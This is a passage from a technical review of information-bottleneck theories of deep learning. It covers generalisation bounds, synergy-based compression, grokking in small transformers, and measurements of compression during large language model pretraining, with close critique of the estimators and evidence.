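I(X;T|Y) is the surplus information from the account of neural collapse, I(X;T) − I(T;Y). Unlike I(X;T), it can reach zero without any loss of label information. The new limit also grows much more slowly with information than the early one. With 20 bits of information and 10,000 examples, the early formula gives a limit of about 7, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. With 20 bits of surplus information and the same number of examples, the new formula gives about 0.05, before multiplying by constants that could be large.

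For a representation learned from the training examples, the main term becomes

I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S)

where φ is the encoder, the part of the network that produces T, and S is the training set. I(φ;S) measures how much the learned encoder reveals about the particular examples used to train it. For the memorising network this amount is very large, because the encoder contains a list of training images, so the theorem no longer promises a small gap. A low I(X;T) helps only if the encoder has not stored too much about its examples. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe compression as one way to control the gap, not a necessary one.

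The proofs assume finitely many possible inputs and encoders, as on a digital computer. The theorem also works for continuous activity with binned information, if we add a penalty for how much rounding to the bins could change the loss. Wider bins lower the information but raise the penalty, so widening them can't improve the guarantee indefinitely.

The experiments give some support for including both terms. In 216 small networks that sorted points in a plane into five classes, the researchers held I(X;T) roughly constant. Surplus information had a correlation of 0.38 with the generalisation gap, and adding the encoder's information raised this to 0.41. In 540 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the average I(X;T) across layers had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the gap, and the best combined measure reached 0.86. The improvement in linear correlation was larger, from 0.72 for the best measure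 of I(X;T) to 0.85.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those from binary networks. Kawaguchi and colleagues tried to predict the gap between training and test performance, whereas Nothnagel and Geiger looked at accuracy. A network that guesses at random has almost no gap, because it does equally badly on both sets. Strong compression that makes a network underfit can shrink the gap while lowering accuracy.

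Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, question whether the theorem is as favourable as it looks. They see no reason to assume that I(φ;S) stays limited as the training set grows. They also find that the theorem's constants include further entropy of the encoder's weights, and that one multiplying factor might grow like 2^H(T|Y), which would bring back exponential growth. They say they could not resolve these concerns, and they offer no counterexample.

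Their more general objection is that mutual information, being unchanged by any invertible relabelling, ignores how simple a representation is. They instead measure how briefly one can describe the representations of a whole training set and an equally large test set together, using a code that does not depend on which images belong to which set. In a simple case with K categories and n training images, the average gap is at most

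2√[(2 × description length + K + 2) / n]

With 10,000 images and ten categories, a description of 100 nats gives a limit of about 0.29, and one of 1,000 nats gives about 0.90. The guarantee is useful only when the description is very short compared with the number of images. An extended version allows approximate descriptions, so tight clusters can count as compressed even when every image has a slightly different pattern. This version suits ordinary noiseless networks better than a limit based on exact I(X;T).

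### A bottleneck based on synergy

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, change what counts as compression. Their theory uses synergy, the information that input features give only in combination. They define it as

Synergy = I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σᵢ [I(X⁻ⁱ;Y) + I(Xⁱ;Y)]

where Xⁱ is one of N features and X⁻ⁱ is all the others. Their generalised bottleneck keeps the reward for predicting the label but replaces I(X;T) with a complexity term:

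(1/2N) Σᵢ [I(X⁻ⁱ;Q) + I(Xⁱ;Q)]

Q combines the network's predictions with the true labels and gives more weight to pairs that occur together more often than chance. If every prediction is correct, Q is the label. The table gives the values in bits for a network that makes no errors, where each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| What determines the label | I(X;Y) | Synergy | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
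| Whether two independent inputs differ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The first of two independent inputs | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either of two inputs that are always equal | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The output carries 1 bit about the input in all three cases, but the complexity differs. A fall in the complexity term means that the output depends less on the information in single features alone, or in all features but one. The term doesn't involve the hidden layers, so a fall in it is not compression in the sense of a fall in I(X;T) and can't show whether those layers discard image detail.

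Westphal and colleagues argue that synergistic functions generalise better. They compare functions whose outputs carry the same total information about the input and some added noise together. The more synergistic function carries less information about each alone, and they argue that both reductions help generalisation. Their argument about the input relies on the disputed link between compression and generalisation, while their argument about the noise assumes that an output with little information about the noise is also less sensitive to it. But a function that reports whether an odd number of inputs are on is highly synergistic, and its output changes whenever any single input flips.

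They also report that ResNets with more synergy between images and random alterations, such as crops and flips, had smaller generalisation gaps (correlation −0.79). The networks ranged from 20 to 110 layers, so their depth might explain both differences.

In small networks on the 12-bit task, binned estimates of ordinary I(X;T) showed compression only with tanh. The new complexity term fell with all five activation functions tested, including ReLU. Binned estimates of this term also fell in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, but neither kernel density estimation nor a method based on Gaussian distributions gave interpretable phases for these networks. The binned estimates used 5,000 images, with 50 components per image and 30 bins. Almost every image probably had its own combination of bins, so the sampling problem that Nothnagel and Geiger describe may affect these estimates too.

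### Grokking and the two-phase account

Grokking, in which a network improves on new data only after its training error reaches zero, seems to offer the most direct support for a second phase of learning. Something in the network must change after that point, and compression is one candidate.

de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics*, tested the timing in small transformers with two layers. (This is the published version of *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*.) One task was division modulo 96, a form of arithmetic in which numbers start again at 0 after 95. The other was to work out the result of applying two rearrangements of five objects in turn. The networks trained on 40% of the possible division problems or 50% of the rearrangement problems, and the researchers tested them on the rest.

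In the division task, training error fell to zero after about 5,000 steps, but test accuracy reached its maximum only after about 100,000. Estimated I(X;T) peaked at about the time the network had fitted its training examples, then fell until about when test accuracy stopped improving. For the rearrangements, the estimate peaked at around 100,000 steps, when test accuracy began to rise, and settled several hundred thousand steps later. In both tasks, test loss fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The second fall began when estimated I(X;T) peaked.

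de Mello Koch and Ghosh interpret the second phase as a kind of forgetting. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a different linear function in each. Earlier studies of grokking found that the boundaries between regions first crowd around the training examples and later move away, so small changes to an example no longer push it into another region. de Mello Koch and Ghosh suggest that regions disappear when boundaries stop crossing, leave the space of inputs or merge. They did not count regions in their own networks, and they call their proposal speculative.

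The matching times suggest a link between lower information and better generalisation, but they come from only two artificial tasks. The researchers estimated information by binning the activity of hidden units, so clustering of that activity could by itself explain the fall in the estimates. The timing also doesn't show that lower information causes better generalisation, because both could result from the network replacing memorised answers with a general rule.

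Clustering might be enough to explain grokking without any true loss of information. In Sakamoto and Sato's MNIST experiments, training images of different digits were already well separated when the network overfitted, but new images of the same digit were still scattered, and many lay on the wrong side of the boundary. Later, the new images also gathered around their category averages, and test accuracy rose to 88%. At every strength of weight decay tested, training images of the same digit moved closer together when test accuracy improved, not when the network first fitted the training labels.

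Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the networks in de Mello Koch and Ghosh's main experiments grokked without it. Sakamoto and Sato's theorem gives no finite time by which clusters must form without weight decay, and they leave open how clusters might form in that case. Adding weight decay made grokking start earlier, as the theorem would suggest, and the changes in information and test accuracy still coincided.

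## Compression in the training of large language models

The transformers that grokked arithmetic were small and trained on the same problems many times, whereas a large language model can have billions of weights and often sees each piece of its training text only once. It learns to predict each token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of information in such models during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn from general text. The researchers conclude that the models first fit and then compress, as the information-bottleneck account predicts, and end up close to the best possible compression.

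### Preceding and following text

Here X is the text up to and including the current token, and T is a layer's vector of activity at that token. Conklin and colleagues count all the text after that token as Y, not just the next token the model is predicting, because the model also uses the current token's vector in later predictions, and training adjusts the vector to help with them.

Long passages seldom occur twice, so their probabilities are impossible to estimate. The researchers therefore shorten X and Y to the same length, between one and four tokens. With one token, X is the current token and Y is the next. With two, X is the previous and current tokens, and Y is the next two. T is always the vector for the current token alone.

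When X includes only part of the input, I(X;T) can fall even as the layer gains information about the whole input. Suppose the current token is A or B, the previous one is C or D, and all four pairs are equally likely. Early in training, a layer has one pattern for A and another for B, so it carries 1 bit about the current token and 1 bit about the pair. Later it has three patterns: one for A after C, one for B after D, and one that the other two pairs share. It now carries 1.5 bits about the pair but only 0.5 bits about the current token, so it appears to have compressed if X is the current token alone.

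*Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) describes a similar change in BERT, an older model that learns to fill in missing words. Early in training, BERT's vectors quickly separated by token. Then the vectors for different tokens overlapped more, while two- and three-token sequences became easier to tell apart.

### The soft-entropy estimator

Sorting every unit's activity into bins, as in 2017, would take too much memory in layers with thousands of units. Conklin and colleagues instead use the soft-entropy estimator, which comes from Conklin's thesis. It has five steps:

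1. Scale each vector to length 1, which leaves only its direction.
2. Draw 100 random directions and compute the cosine, c, of the angle between the vector and each of them.
3. Divide the vector among the 100 directions, giving direction i the share exp(cᵢ/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/ε). The smaller the constant ε, the more of the vector goes to the closest directions.
4. Average the shares over all the tokens in the text samples.
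5. Take the entropy of the average shares and divide it by log 100, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

The entropy is high when the vectors point in many different directions. To obtain I(X;T), the researchers repeat the last two steps separately for the vectors of each token or short sequence. They average these entropies, weighted by how often each token or sequence occurs, and subtract this average from the overall entropy. They then average the difference over all the layers.

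In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so its cosine with that vector is close to zero and ε must be small too. For vectors of 5,120 numbers, the researchers' formula gives an ε of about 0.0046. At that ε, a direction with a cosine of 0.03 gets nearly 80 times the share of one with a cosine of 0.01.

The estimate cannot exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, whereas identifying one of 50,000 equally common tokens takes 15.6 bits. Among finished models, the highest value for the current token was 0.15, or about 1 bit. The estimates therefore describe only coarsely how the vectors are arranged. Conklin and colleagues claim only that their measure allows comparisons on the same text, not that it gives the true entropy.

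The estimator treats two vectors that point the same way as identical, even if one is ten times as long. The researchers cite evidence that length mostly reflects how common a word is, but the estimator misses anything else that length encodes. Averaging over layers also hides differences between them. If information falls in half the layers and rises equally in the other half, the average stays the same. *Logic Before Language* (2026) found that expansion and contraction differed in timing and size between layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in finished models, the effective number of directions in which the vectors vary also changes with depth.

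### Expansion and contraction during pretraining

The main results come from OLMo2, a family of models whose developers released copies from many points in pretraining. Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of web text through each copy. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the following text rose first. I(X;T) then fell slowly for most of pretraining, starting around when the prediction error began to level off.

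During the contraction, I(T;Y) held steady with one token but fell along with I(X;T) with three or four. The researchers suggest that longer stretches of preceding and following text have nearly the same distribution, so it is hard to compress one without the other. In bottleneck terms, a fall in both quantities looks more like a move to a smaller β than the removal of irrelevant detail.

The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model expanded, then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the proposed optimum. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress, but their results from two other model families, Pythia and SmolLM2, complicate this conclusion. The table orders five models by the approximate amount of training text per parameter.

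| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Later path |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 43 | Still expanding late in training |
| Pythia 1.4B | 210 | Contracts |
| OLMo2 7B | 570 | Contracts |
| OLMo2 1B | 4,000 | Oscillates and drifts away from the optimum |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 6,500 | Contracts, but stays further from the optimum than OLMo2 7B |

The smaller Pythia model compressed and the larger one did not, which is evidence against a fixed threshold at 7 billion parameters. The amount of training text relative to the model's size may matter more, and the researchers offer a similar explanation. Five models from three families, trained on different data with different methods, are too few to settle the question.

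### Benchmark scores and human preferences

Conklin and colleagues use the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), which they call optimality, to summarise how well a model compresses. They compared it with average scores on six benchmarks for 47 finished models from six families. When X was just the current token and Y just the next one, optimality had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the scores. The correlation was −0.38 for I(X;T) alone and a non-significant 0.08 for I(T;Y) alone. The better models mainly carried less information about the current token, rather than more about the next one.

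A larger share of their information also concerned the tokens just before the current one. Lower token information may therefore be a by-product of vectors that depend more on context, as in the example with A and B. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so the correlation cannot show that compression improves performance. On the one benchmark that tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the ratio barely predicted performance (0.07).

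The researchers also took prompts with two answers, one of which people had preferred, and estimated how much information the vectors carried about which answer that was. Across the 47 models, this preference information had a correlation of 0.76 with average benchmark scores. The correlation is stronger than the one for the ratio, but it is not evidence for compression, because models with more preference information tended to score higher. The preferred answers also tended to be more relevant or more correct, so the measure may partly reflect how well a model recognises a good answer.

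In the companion essay *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin describes later training on human preferences as a change of Y that removes information useful only for continuing a text. There is little sign of such a loss in the models that Conklin and colleagues compared before and after this training. Preference information often rose, while I(X;T) hardly changed.

### How close the models come to the optimum

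Conklin and colleagues judge how close a model is to optimal by its distance from the line I(X;T) = I(T;Y). No model should lie above this line, because the data processing inequality prevents I(T;Y) from exceeding I(X;T). They acknowledge that the true information-bottleneck curve is generally lower. When each input has exactly one correct label, the curve follows the line until I(T;Y) reaches its maximum, but a text usually has more than one possible continuation.

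The ratio of a representation's information about Y to its information about X does not measure its distance from the true optimum. Suppose X is a fair coin toss and Y matches it 90% of the time. A representation that keeps all of X carries 1 bit about X and 0.53 bits about Y. This is the most any representation with 1 bit about X can carry about Y, but its ratio is only 0.53. No representation of this X can have a ratio above 0.64. The highest possible ratio may also differ between model families that divide text into tokens differently.

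A loose limit doesn't by itself undermine the claim. The true curve lies between the model and the line, so a model close to the line must be even closer to the curve. But this reasoning requires T to depend on the text only through X, which is false once X is shortened. For example, in a text that alternates between two tokens, each chosen independently by a coin toss, the next token always equals the previous one. A vector that encodes only the previous token carries 0 bits about the current token and 1 bit about the next, which puts it well above the line. Some of the four-token estimates did cross the line, which the researchers attribute to noise from rare sequences.

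They also tried to compute the true curve by applying the three self-consistent equations in turn, but this worked only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. They used the result to find where the curve flattens and assumed that the curve was a straight line up to that point. The evidence shows that the ratio rises late in the pretraining of the larger OLMo2 models, but not that these models approach the true optimum.

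### Whether the estimator could create the two phases

In small tanh networks, growing weights pushed activity into the end bins and lowered the estimates. Here, growth in vector length alone cannot lower the estimate, because the estimator does not depend on length. But the estimate can still fall when vectors point in more similar directions. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees apart. Adding (10, 10) to both leaves them about 5 degrees apart, so they get much more similar shares. No information is lost, since the next layer could subtract (10, 10).

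Language models' vectors often point in similar directions. *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites an average cosine of about 0.99 between BERT's vectors for different texts, and warns that this weakens any measure based on angles. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) cites evidence that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate cosines in transformers. If a component shared by all the vectors shrank and then grew during pretraining, the estimates could rise and then fall without any change in information.

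Conklin and colleagues repeated their analysis with 50 random directions instead of 100, with two other collections of text, and with every token weighted equally. The two phases appeared each time, so the choice of text or the number of directions is unlikely to explain them. But all these checks measure angles from the origin, so a component shared by all the vectors would affect every result. Subtracting the average vector first would test for this more directly. Conklin had earlier checked the estimator against Gaussian distributions with known entropy and found small errors, but those distributions had 16 to 256 dimensions, far fewer than the vectors of a large model.

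### Other measures of the same change

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed OLMo2 and Pythia with a different measure, the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 1.2. The measure describes variation around the average vector, so a component common to all vectors does not affect it.

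They found a brief collapse at the start of pretraining, then a two- to threefold expansion, then a contraction. Because this measure has different weaknesses from soft entropy, the agreement between them makes it more likely that the geometry really changed. The same phases appeared in models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, which is further evidence against a size threshold. In OLMo2 7B, a second expansion may have begun late in training.

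The models' predictions change in a similar way. In *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025) measured how quickly the number of near-matching predictions grows as the definition of a match loosens. The resulting correlation dimension dropped early in pretraining, rose, and then slowly declined. Westphal and colleagues used a kernel density estimate to study BERT as they trained it further on a specific task, and found fitting followed by weaker, gradual compression.

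Other results vary more between models. Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, counted the directions needed to reconstruct each layer's activity and tracked how unevenly these counts were distributed across layers. The unevenness grew at first in 20 of 21 training runs. It later fell by 53% in OLMo2 7B but stayed within 10% of its peak in all eight Pythia runs. OLMo2 may therefore not be typical of language models, and an average over layers would hide this difference.

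Li and colleagues also tested whether the weak directions still matter after pretraining. When they kept only the ten strongest directions in OLMo2 7B, its accuracy on science questions fell from 97% to about 16%. When they removed only those ten, accuracy stayed at 97%. The directions that contribute least to the effective rank hold information the model needs, so a fall in effective rank does not show that this information is lost.

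To look for a cause, they trained a simple linear network to sort inputs into classes. It contracted only when some classes were more common than others and the network had fewer dimensions than classes. It did not contract when they replaced cross-entropy with a squared-error loss. The contraction came as the network began to separate the rare classes, not as it lost distinctions it had already learned. It separated the rare classes largely by reusing the directions that were already strongest.
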